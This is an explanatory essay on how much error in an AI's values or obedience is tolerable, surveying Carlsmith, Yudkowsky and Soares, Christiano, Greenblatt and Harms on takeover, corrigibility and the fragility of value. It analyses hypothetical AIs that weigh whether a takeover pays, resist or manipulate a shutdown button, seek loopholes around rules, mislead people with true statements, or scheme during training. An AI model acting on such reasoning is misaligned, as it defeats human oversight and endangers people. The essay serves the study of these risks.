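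Yao says the result still holds if some error is allowed, but the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest error rate a faulty system could have, which amounts to allowing no errors. Looser standards can be easy to test. If 300 random inputs produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion inputs, and even then the bound would apply only to inputs like those tested.

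Another of Yao's theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up none of the space of possible policies. In Yao's own simulation, however, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies, or about 186, had a hazard rate below 1%. That share is small but clearly not zero, and training searches for good policies instead of picking them at random.

The claim that tolerance must approach zero is also doubtful. It concerns how much risk society will accept, not how large an error leads to catastrophe, and it assumes that the possible harm grows without limit. If human extinction is the worst case, the acceptable risk could level off at a very low figure above zero. Yao's strongest point is that seeing even one example of a one-in-a-million disaster takes about a million trials on average, and people can't safely learn about extinction from experience.

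## What does a small error put at risk?

An AI's error could be too small to get anyone killed but still deprive people of most of the future's value. Even an AI with no error might take control from them. So the error tolerances for control, survival and the future's value may all differ.

### Control when takeover is easy

Carlsmith identifies three places where value fragility, the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly different values is worth little, might enter an argument about AI takeover. It might indicate how good the world would be after a takeover, explain why an AI that could take over easily would do so, or explain why an AI would attempt a takeover that could well fail.

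Fragility matters after a takeover, because the AI's goals then determine what happens and nobody can overrule them. It has much less effect on whether an AI would carry out an easy takeover. Suppose an AI expects to get 99% of what it wants in a world run by people. If it could take control without losing or risking anything, it would still gain the last 1%. As noted earlier, even an AI with perfect long-term goals has this incentive to take control.

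Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, traces this conclusion to the classic arguments' assumption that a superintelligence could take over by many different routes and be nearly certain of success. Such an AI need not worry about failing. A rule against lying or killing blocks only some of the routes, and the AI can look for one that the rule, as it understands it, does not cover. It then needs only something to gain from taking over, and almost any long-term goal provides that.

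The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith uses the example to show how little risk a takeover would have to carry for such an AI to prefer it. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, not attempting a takeover would start to look better.

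An AI might refuse to take over, even if it could do so without effort or risk, if it objected to ruling people without their consent, perhaps because it valued fairness or legitimacy for their own sake. When takeover is easy, human control depends on this kind of objection.

### Control when takeover is hard

If an attempt might fail, an AI has more to weigh. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes four factors, which he calls satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion, and considers the odds of success separately. His example is an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she could spend only as a fugitive with a new identity. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid what happens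 if the theft fails, especially getting caught.

In a simplified version where the factors just add up, an AI attempts a takeover when

p · (A − I) + (1 − p) · F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is what power is worth to the AI, I is how much it dislikes what it must do to get power, F is the value of a failed attempt, and S is the value of its best peaceful option. The table sets A at 1 and takes the peaceful option to be a world run by people.

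| Value to the AI of a human-run world (S) | Inhibition (I) | Value of a failed attempt (F) | Takeover pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 73% |

Fragility matters here because it can lower the AI's satisfaction. Besides the usual worry that people would hate the AI's ideal future, the AI might hate theirs. Suppose people stay in control and use advanced technology to optimise the future hard for human values. If the AI's values differ slightly from theirs and fragility holds in both directions, the AI will consider that future nearly worthless. Its satisfaction in the table then falls from 0.99 to about 0.1, and a takeover with even a 15% chance of success becomes worth attempting if nothing else holds the AI back.

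This might not happen, for several reasons. An AI with short-term or modest wants could be content with a human-run world, especially if people credibly promised it a small share of resources. Each AI also gains less from taking control if it has to cooperate with others to do so. If ten AIs with unrelated goals split control equally, and each values resources in proportion to their quantity, success is worth only 0.1 to each of them, where sole control is worth 1. An AI that already values a human-run world at 0.1 would then have nothing to gain, even if success were certain.

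Readers who commented on Carlsmith's 2024 post disagreed about how good the peaceful option would look to AIs. One expected AIs to value it at close to zero, because their goals would barely overlap with human ones and people would not manage to commit to sharing the future. Another argued that an AI with alien goals could sell its labour and buy what it wanted, which might be better than fighting a damaging war against people and other AIs. This argument is reasonable for AIs that face real opposition, but the AI would have to trust people to respect its property, and it would have less reason to trade as conquest became easier.

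Carlsmith concludes that safety can come from combining motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, with option control, which shapes what it is able to do. Societies prevent theft in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. The AI in the last row of the table has badly flawed goals from a human point of view, yet it stays peaceful while its chance of success is below 73%. So people can tolerate larger errors in an AI's goals when they can keep its chance of success low. This extra tolerance disappears as that chance approaches 100%.

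### Would an AI that cared slightly spare people?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. An indifferent AI could use the energy stored in living things, or let the Earth freeze by enclosing or dismantling the sun. It would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who might build a rival superintelligence.

In the comments, Christiano replies that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI's growth while it kept the Earth habitable, and he expects a delay of about a month. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend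 much more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods that most people doubt exist. Christiano thinks it plausible that a mind with messy preferences would care at least a little about the civilisation that created it.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts this would do people any good. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit in the right way is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reasoning. An AI with the full set of human values at a very low weight might set aside a small, pleasant corner of the universe for people, but one with only a few humanlike drives might not. If it liked preserving things, for example, it might preserve an edited version of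 humanity, much as nature lovers might remove agonising parasites from the wild if they could.

Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every request, including one to destroy humanity. It might satisfy spite and vengeance as readily as love. It might move everyone's minds into a simulation and leave them alone, allowing the first person to master the system to rule the rest forever. The book argues that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way" to give them anything worth having.

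Yudkowsky and Soares qualify this in a footnote, where they deny that an AI's values would have to be impossibly perfect. In principle, developers could build an AI that does what people mean, without listing and weighting every human value. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this far beyond current methods, especially for developers in a race. They think the target is far too small for present training to hit, which is a weaker claim than saying that no error is tolerable.

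Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. In many of the book's examples, people are still alive but would hate their lives. Soares does not count replacing people with an optimised imitation as sparing humanity. If the question is whether living humans would still exist, Christiano's argument is strong, because a preference for keeping people alive need not be accurate in every detail to outweigh a gain of one part in a billion. It is much weaker as an argument that their lives would be good.

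An AI that cared slightly about people might also kill them during a struggle for power, because sparing them would then put far more than a billionth of its resources at risk. Christiano himself puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thinks the most likely reason is conflict between AIs, in which gaining a few days or seizing resources from people could decide who wins. A weak AI might also kill people because it couldn't find another way to stop them resisting.

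Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2025, attempts a fuller estimate. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of all living people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. The three causes he considers contribute roughly as follows:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI industry destroys the conditions people need to live | 15% |
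| AIs kill people in order to take or keep power | 5% |
| AIs actively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them | 4% |

The first figure depends on how likely AIs are to have some motive for keeping people alive, which Greenblatt puts at 85%. The AI might care about people itself, or other powerful beings, such as aliens it expects to trade with, might reward it for sparing people. A small motive could still be too weak if the AI was impatient or in an industrial race, so he puts the chance of a sufficient motive at about 70%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

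A commenter on the notes puts the chance that an AI would have any such motive at only 10–15%. If 12% replaces Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a small motive protects people falls from about 70% to about 10%. Most of the difference between a hopeful and a bleak forecast therefore comes from this one probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, instead doubts the range of outcomes. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back rather than die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. If he is right, an average of 50% deaths could be accurate even though very few takeovers would kill close to half of humanity.

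The same commenter on Greenblatt's notes uses an example to distinguish human survival from the value of the future. In it, an AI loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 10 points for every star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 for every star it keeps. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But it would never give people a star that they didn't need to survive. People would avoid extinction but lose almost everything they might have built.

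### How narrow is a great future?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many possible futures come close to the best one. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and any worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

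Common-sense utopia is a thought experiment about a world in which 100 billion happy people live free from war and needless suffering, surrounded by restored nature. On many moral views this world would fall far short of ideal, even though it sounds close. If more happy lives always make the world better, a civilisation that stays around one star wastes the rest of the universe. A society might also mistreat huge numbers of conscious digital minds. It might fill space with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship were what mattered, or pursue knowledge and friendship when bliss was what mattered. The inhabitants might never recognise any of these as mistakes.

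Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product, the value of the future, averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

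Small errors do more damage in the product model than in the additive models discussed earlier. Five factors at 0.9 give a future worth 0.59, and twenty give one worth 0.12. A single factor at 0.1 reduces the future's value to 0.1 even if all the others are perfect. But multiplying the factors also implies, implausibly, that a world full of happy and free people who are all alike is no better than extinction, because its diversity is zero. Many people would think such a world had lost something important but was still very good.

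Their second argument does not depend on the product model. They sort moral views into fussy ones, on which very few futures are mostly great, and easygoing ones, on which many are. A view is fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to resources, because a mostly great future would then require using most of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies in nearly the best way. Filling only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

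Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many views that put an upper limit on value are fussy too, even though a civilisation could get close to the limit with fewer resources. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and the view adds up good and bad things separately, a small amount of bad can cancel much of the good. Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to get more than halfway to the limit for good things, and the limit for bad things is just as large. One star system of misery would then cancel more than half of all the value that people could achieve, even in a civilisation that fills the universe.

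They do find one easygoing view, which subtracts the bad things from the good before applying the limit. But on this view, if a million galaxies of good lives were exactly offset by a million galaxies of equally bad ones, adding one star system of happy people would make the future mostly great. They find this hard to accept. People who trust their intuitions about common-sense utopia might reasonably object that the fussy views have implications just as strange, such as that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed wonderful world.

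A narrow target is also a problem for futures that people control. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss errors that human societies could make without AI, and they leave open whether people would converge on the right values or reach a good result through bargaining. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, people would reach one worth 0.1 by themselves, and a slightly misaligned AI would produce one worth 0.08. The AI's future falls 0.92 short of the best possible one, but the AI's error accounts for only 0.02 of that. To judge error tolerance, it is again more useful to compare the AI's future with the one people would reach without it.

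Scoring futures as fractions of the best one can also make low-scoring futures seem worse than they are. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a very small fraction of the best possible value is barren. Today's world without any harm or pain might score that low, and most people would be overjoyed to live in it.

### Could AIs create a valuable future without us?

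Some people doubt that a future run by misaligned AIs would be worthless. AIs might be conscious and want to make themselves happy, and their happiness would then count morally even if they didn't share human goals. They learn about morality from human writing, so they might also care about the welfare of others. Most humans are not trying to maximise happiness in the universe, so it isn't obvious that they would produce more of it than AIs would. On this view, replacing human control with AI control could be terrible for people alive today without making the long-term future much worse.

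One reply is that great value is unlikely to be a by-product of other activities. If some ways of using a computer create far more happiness than others, most of the value will come from agents who deliberately search for the best ways. Even two agents who wanted good experiences might disagree about which experiences were good, so one agent's ideal world could be worth only a hundredth as much by the other's standards. Training may also produce AIs that want particular results in the world and don't want to feel anything.

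Yudkowsky and Soares think that non-humans matter too. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes their values as broadly cosmopolitan. They expect that AIs would not fulfil those values, and they regard that as a tragedy. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore mostly about what AIs would want and whether AIs would be conscious. Neither side has strong evidence about minds that do not yet exist. The optimists have a point against counting every AI-run future as a total loss, but an AI's happiness would not compensate the people it killed or ruled.

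### When a near miss is worse than a complete miss

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that an AI with nearly human values could be worse than one with entirely different values. The arguments so far rest mostly on the opposite assumption, that the result improves as an AI's values get closer to human ones. A paperclip maximiser has little use for conscious beings and might leave the universe almost lifeless. An AI with nearly human values might fill the universe with minds because it had correctly learned that people value them. If it was wrong about how those minds should live, they could suffer on an enormous scale.

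The railway agent that wrongly ranks a crash highest is a small example of a near miss, since at high optimisation power it does more harm than an agent indifferent between all four settings.

How bad a near miss would be depends partly on how much weight suffering deserves. Suppose an AI creates a vast population in which 95% live well and 5% suffer terribly. If each good life counts as +1 and each terrible life as −1, this future is far better than an empty universe. If a terrible life counts for more than 19 good ones, it is worse. Many people would accept a weight that high for the most extreme suffering, though others would say that no such weighting makes sense.

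The risk also depends on which errors are likely. Greenblatt thinks an AI could end up with odd preferences about people because people feature so heavily in its training. That might make the future somewhat worse than nothing, but probably much less bad than one in which an agent deliberately maximised suffering. He also considers such preferences unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not keep such a specific interest in people. A complete failure of alignment might also lead to suffering, because an indifferent AI might simulate conscious creatures or build conscious workers if they were useful.

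Even if near misses of this kind are rare, error tolerance may not be a single threshold with safety below it and disaster above. If developers make an AI care about conscious beings before they correct its ideas about how to treat them, the outcome could be worse than if it had stayed indifferent. For anyone who gives suffering great weight, the order in which developers remove errors may matter as much as how many they remove.

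## Is obedience a more forgiving target than shared values?

Developers might avoid the need for near-perfect values by building an AI that obeys people instead of one that shares their goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of safe AI. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after reflection, so they could let it shape the future without keeping any power to stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what people want, but somehow still doesn't kill them or take over. Most writers use "corrigible" more narrowly, for an AI that accepts correction, retraining and shutdown while remaining useful. Carlsmith points out that an agent can fit Yudkowsky's meaning without fitting the narrower one. People don't fully share one another's values and aren't trying to wipe each other out, yet they would resist anyone who tried to kill or brainwash them.

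Carlsmith grants that a sovereign may need exactly right values and that present training would probably not supply them. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, whether by resisting shutdown or by seizing power. He argues that such an AI could have quite alien motives and still be safe. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says he was speaking only for himself.)

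### Motives about actions

An agent that cares about outcomes might try to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it would tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. An agent with a motive about actions considers only whether what it is about to do is a lie, so it refuses to lie today even if it foresees that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

Carlsmith wants AI to choose each action based only on whether that action follows its instructions. Such an AI would let people switch it off. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't follow any once it is off.

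Companies will still want AI that pursues long-term results, such as profits over the next ten years. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The AI would pursue profit because it was instructed to, and it would stop when the instruction changed. Commercial tasks also last years rather than the lifetime of the universe, and some useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour, needs no long-term goal.

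He gives two reasons to expect motives about actions to tolerate more error. One is that they work as filters. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. This is like deciding whether a photograph shows a cat, which takes a less accurate concept of a cat than designing the most cat-like image possible.

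The other reason is that errors in these motives are less likely to lead to a struggle for power. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may do something odd, but unlike a long-term goal, the mistake doesn't by itself give it a reason to take over the world.

Carlsmith imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second is safe too, provided that those lies also violate schmonesty. People's concepts of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, but we seldom expect this to make one honest person cheat where another wouldn't.

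How reassuring this is depends on how many chances the AI gets to escape human control by lying and how often schmonesty permits the lie. Nobody knows either number. Suppose the AI gets 200 chances. If schmonesty has an independent 1% chance of permitting the lie each time, the chance that it permits at least one is about 87%. If the chance each time is one in a million, the total is about 0.02%.

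Carlsmith mainly objects that pessimists have argued for the fragility of value but not of corrigibility. To show that corrigibility is fragile, they would have to show that a change in an AI's criteria for choosing actions that is too slight to affect its behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic bid for power.

### Would a powerful AI keep such motives?

Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will behave as if they were maximising a utility function, a single, consistent measure of how good outcomes are. He relies on coherence arguments, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with, three pennies poorer. An agent that won't tell one lie to prevent five doesn't seem to be maximising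 anything consistent over time, so perhaps a powerful AI would not be motivated in this way.

Carlsmith replies that this agent need not have circular preferences. On Monday it ranks its options consistently, giving great weight to not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday it gives the same weight to not lying on Tuesday. The theorems don't involve time, so they don't rule out this change. Even if the change did put the agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage might be small. People's success depends far more on charm and energy than on whether someone could trick them into a series of losing trades.

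This shows that a capable agent could have motives about actions, but not that training will produce them or that they will last. An AI with a ten-year project may have a reason to stop its future self from abandoning the project. Carlsmith thinks this kind of tension captures the worry better than any theorem about utility. For example, an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money, so the better it is at making money, the more pressure it puts on the rule.

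#### The nearest unblocked strategy

An AI with a reason to seek power may look for the closest route that its rules don't block. If it won't lie, for example, it might mislead people using only true statements, or build another AI to lie for it.

Suppose there are 10,000 routes to power and each rule independently blocks 90% of them. Three rules would still leave about 10. If there were only 20 routes, the expected number left would be 0.02. Carlsmith's reply is essentially that the objection is very strong against an AI with countless ways to take over, but much weaker if people have restricted its options.

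He adds that the objection would apply equally to an AI with perfectly human ideals of virtue, since it too could look for a virtuous-seeming way to take over. The problem therefore doesn't come from slight errors in the AI's concepts. Instructing the AI to behave corrigibly in general might work better than giving it a list of forbidden acts, and developers could use other obedient AIs to search for loopholes. That would help only if the AI already followed instructions reliably.

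#### How much a rule must weigh

A rule can also fail because the AI doesn't care enough about it. An AI that only slightly dislikes lying might decide that control of the world is worth a lie. Carlsmith opposes making the rule absolute, because an AI too anxious about breaking it would be of little use.

In the simple takeover formula given earlier, an AI that values power at 1 and a human-run world at 0.1, and is certain a takeover would succeed, holds back only if its reluctance is at least 0.9. Developers wouldn't have to set the reluctance precisely, since 0.95 and 5 would prevent the takeover equally well. But they would have to be sure it was above 0.9, and because greater reluctance makes the AI less useful, there is a limit to how far above 0.9 they would want to go.

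The meaning of a rule may change too. If an AI learned its concept of lying under one picture of the world, the concept might not apply clearly once the AI adopted a very different picture. Carlsmith lists this as a further problem and does not claim to have solved it.

#### Predicting strange motives

An AI's obedience might come from a mix of alien drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training. Developers would then find it hard to predict what the AI would do when it first had a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because greater intelligence would give it more options. They compare this to human evolution, which gave people a desire for sex that led to children until people invented contraception.

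Carlsmith accepts that alien motives add uncertainty, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conclude too quickly that imperfect generalisation will be catastrophic. He gives the example of image classifiers, which are useful despite making mistakes that no human would make. Developers could also reduce how far an AI's training has to generalise by increasing its capability only while it has no route to power, then testing and retraining it at that level before giving it more freedom.

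Carlsmith doesn't claim this answers every version of the worry. A scheming AI might give correct answers in order to mislead its developers about what it will do later, which an image classifier never does, and he says he is very worried about that. He also thinks an AI that could destroy the world should meet a far higher standard of reliability than a classifier.

He is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe. He calls relying on obedient superintelligences with strange drives "an extremely scary situation" and wants people to try very hard to avoid it. He is therefore arguing partly that researchers should use the time this tolerance gives them to find a more exact method.

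### Does intelligence make an AI incorrigible?

Yudkowsky and Soares helped introduce corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, but they now doubt that anyone can achieve it with current methods. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with the point that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Someone who doesn't want to commit murder should therefore refuse a pill that would make her enjoy it.

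Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper argument is that the thinking that makes an AI useful would also help it get around human correction. People value a capable AI because it finds unexpected solutions and works around obstacles, and a human trying to correct it is an obstacle to whatever it is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. They expect training to produce a brittle imitation of it that looks right in tests and fails as the AI becomes more capable. They think trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably spoil one quality or the other.

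*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces an account of an early attempt to solve a simple case of corrigibility. An AI has one utility function for following instructions and another for shutting down cleanly, and a button is supposed to switch it from the first to the second. While the AI is using the first function, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

An obvious repair is a combined function that scores instruction-following if nobody has pressed the button and shutdown if somebody has, but this can still give the AI a reason to control whether the button is pressed. If the AI expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will try to stop its user from pressing the button. If designers rescale the shutdown score to 10, the AI becomes indifferent, but only until its expected scores change. If a setback lowers the value of carrying on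 to 7, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening the user.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held workshops on this with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody found a good answer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the world has put very little effort into the problem compared with, say, string theory.

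Carlsmith thinks much of this research was misdirected because it began with an agent that maximises a consistent utility function and then tried to make it accept correction. An AI that rules out actions that resist shutdown doesn't compare the utility of resisting with the utility of accepting. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a natural design for a correctable AI should show up in simple models, and that the real world will only add complications.

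The failed attempts are moderate evidence that corrigibility is difficult, and weaker evidence that it is impossible, because few people tried and they assumed a lot about the agent. But nobody has worked out Carlsmith's alternative in comparable detail, so it may have problems of its own. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that intelligent, self-aware minds strongly tend to pursue their own ends, and that anyone who tries to build a willing servant will always be working against that tendency.

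If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a capable AI with almost any long-term goal will resist correction. Fixing the last small errors in its values would not prevent this resistance.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano gives a different reason to think that obedience is forgiving. He claims that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning a range of imperfect starting points from which an AI would move towards better alignment. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, quotes the argument, which goes roughly as follows.

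1. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an AI has a distorted version of human preferences, it will tend to pass the distortion on.
2. A corrigible AI prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even where its own are different.
3. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.
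4. It therefore helps to correct its own errors, and each generation can be closer to the target than the last.
5. Developers only have to get close enough for this process to begin.

As a toy example, suppose each round of correction removes half of the remaining error and introduces 0.02 of new error. The error then settles at 0.04, whether it starts at 0.1 or at 0.6. But if an AI resists correction whenever its error is above 0.7, one that starts at 0.8 never improves. Developers would therefore need an initial error of at most 0.7, which is a much easier target than zero.

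Christiano says the usual view treats alignment like walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He thinks it would be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides would guide developers back if they strayed.

#### Errors that nobody can see

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that developers would stop making progress toward corrigibility long before the important errors were gone. Developers have to notice and understand a problem before they can fix it, so once they have fixed everything their tests can detect, they have nothing to guide further corrections.

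The post compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix the leaks they see, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and preparing for that requires a theory of waves, salt and ageing metal. Developers have no comparable theory of how an AI's motives will change after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants. Training against a problem may also hide it, because the AI might learn to pass the test while keeping the motive that caused the failure.

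In the toy calculation, suppose an AI starts with 0.5 of visible error and 0.1 of hidden error, and each round of correction halves only the visible part. Ignoring any new errors, the visible part falls below 0.02 after five rounds, but the total is still about 0.12. The AI would look almost perfect to its developers even though most of the remaining error was hidden.

A defender of the basin could reply that a corrigible AI would help find the hidden part. The post grants that the AI might notice some flaws in itself, but argues that for most important changes it would be guessing about its future behaviour, just as the developers are. It concludes that the iterative approach is almost certain to fail. That claim is much stronger than the ship analogy can support. It rests on imagining many possible flaws and judging how likely each is, which the post acknowledges could lead someone to overestimate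 the risk. Still, the criticism shows that an AI's willingness to accept correction is not enough if people don't know what to correct.

#### Do human values have a basin too?

Wei Dai raises a different difficulty. The overseer and the corrigible AI, taken together as a single agent, may also have distorted preferences, because the overseer may be wrong about what is valuable. He might give too much weight to a current religion or ideology, prefer advisers who flatter his opinions, or use AI to try exotic experiences that damage his judgement, and the AI would faithfully help him.

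The pair would reach good values in the end only if human values, as well as corrigibility, had a basin of attraction. But if human values have one, an AI that tried to learn them directly could start with errors and still improve, so corrigibility would have less of an advantage than Christiano suggested.

One commenter replies that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a mistake. Dai is not convinced, because an overseer with bad habits of thought could lock in a mistake himself. He suggests that those habits might even be easier to spot if an AI had learned them explicitly and people could examine the result.

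Dai's question matters less when the goal is to prevent extinction or loss of control, since an AI that obeys a prejudiced overseer may be good enough for that. But if the aim is to achieve most of the future's possible value, obedience leaves the hardest part of the problem to people, who may not solve it.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that human values do have a basin, at least for a sufficiently capable AI, and gives three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals, it must care about moving them towards what people want, and it and its developers must be competent enough to make progress without leaving the basin. The AI also must not judge proposed new goals by its current ones.

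These requirements nearly describe corrigibility, so the two basins may depend on the same feature. The post suggests that a capable AI might reason its way to the first two by realising that people built it for a purpose. This is doubtful, because knowing why someone built you doesn't make you care about that purpose. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, notes in an interview with Rob Wiblin that people understand what evolution shaped them to do but use birth control anyway.

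#### An AI that changes what people want

The basin could also move. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagines a billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good, so he asks his valet to teach him. Whether the valet emphasises running costs, moving stories or a particular cause, the lesson will shape what the billionaire ends up valuing, and there may be no neutral way to give it.

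Armstrong infers that an AI can't be strongly corrigible over the long term without working out what people truly value, and that once it has done so, corrigibility adds little. He thinks weaker forms could still serve as training wheels.

Christiano replies in the comments that people can ask an AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to make them believe something, they can tell it to stop. To hide its purpose, it would have to maintain a growing set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure than a subtle misunderstanding. Armstrong responds that an AI can easily mislead people with truthful answers.

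The manipulation might not be deliberate. Another commenter describes an honest AI with a slightly biased grasp of moral philosophy, whose arguments are so clear that its user accepts a false conclusion. If corrigibility means serving the user as he was at the start, nothing pulls the AI back to his original view. If it means serving him as he is now, there may be a basin of attraction, but the AI can move it by changing his views.

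Christiano accepts the second description. He wants AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, and doesn't expect it to eliminate moral error. He also suggests that changes in work, schooling and religion over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values without their endorsement.

Small influences could still add up. If an AI moved its user's views 1% of the remaining distance towards its own each year, it would close about 63% of the gap in a century. Neither would have to notice or intend it. A rule against deliberate manipulation would not prevent this, so small errors could cause large losses through an AI's unintended influence, even if people remained formally in charge.

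### Making corrigibility the only goal

Harms proposes to remove the conflict between obedience and other goals by giving an AI no other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Harms's earlier overview, *0. CAST* (2024), argues that training for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea.

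Suppose an AI wants to cure cancer and also wants to be corrigible. If people decide to switch it off before it finds the cure, wanting to cure cancer gives it a reason to resist. Under Harms's proposal, it would work on cancer only because the people in charge had asked it to, so it would lose nothing it cared about if they shut it down. He expects an almost corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible, which is his version of the basin.

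Carlsmith makes a related point about instruction-following. If a separate rule restrains an AI's ambition, damage to the rule leaves the ambition unrestrained. But if the AI pursues a task only to follow instructions, damage to that motive may also weaken its pursuit of the task, making the AI less useful instead of more dangerous. This seems a good reason to prefer a single motive, although training might not produce such a simple structure.

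Harms's design still needs a reliable way to keep the AI from manipulating people. An AI whose only goal is to empower people might find that goal easier to satisfy if they made certain mistakes, and so could have an incentive to encourage those mistakes. Harms adds a strict preference against manipulating people, but Armstrong's valet example shows how hard it is to define manipulation.

Harms told Wiblin in October 2025 that his plan was "extremely dangerous" and that slowing AI development would be much wiser. He also said that essentially nobody had tested it, so there were no benchmarks or training runs to learn from. He has since withdrawn his mathematical definition of corrigibility, after finding that an agent could satisfy it by ruining the world. He now accepts much of the criticism that testing would stop revealing errors too early. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, former MIRI researcher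 Jeremy Gillen doubts that attempting Harms's plan would make an early superintelligence behave any better.

Harms's intuitive idea of corrigibility seemed simple, but a mistake in the now-withdrawn definition reversed its effect. Corrigibility may tolerate errors in many of an AI's other motives but very few in its own specification.

### What must still be exact?

MIRI's original idea of corrigibility makes this division fairly explicit. The designers would build an AI that understands it may be flawed and therefore defers to them. They would have to get that property right at the start, and could then use it to correct everything else. In this version, there is a basin around the properties that corrigibility lets people repair, but not around corrigibility itself.

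Corrigibility also has to last as the AI grows more confident. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this problem to that of a person who believes in maximising happiness but follows fixed rules because she distrusts her own calculations. If she comes to trust them completely, she no longer has a reason to keep the rules. A corrigible AI would have to keep believing that its goals or reasoning might be wrong, even as it became surer of many other things.

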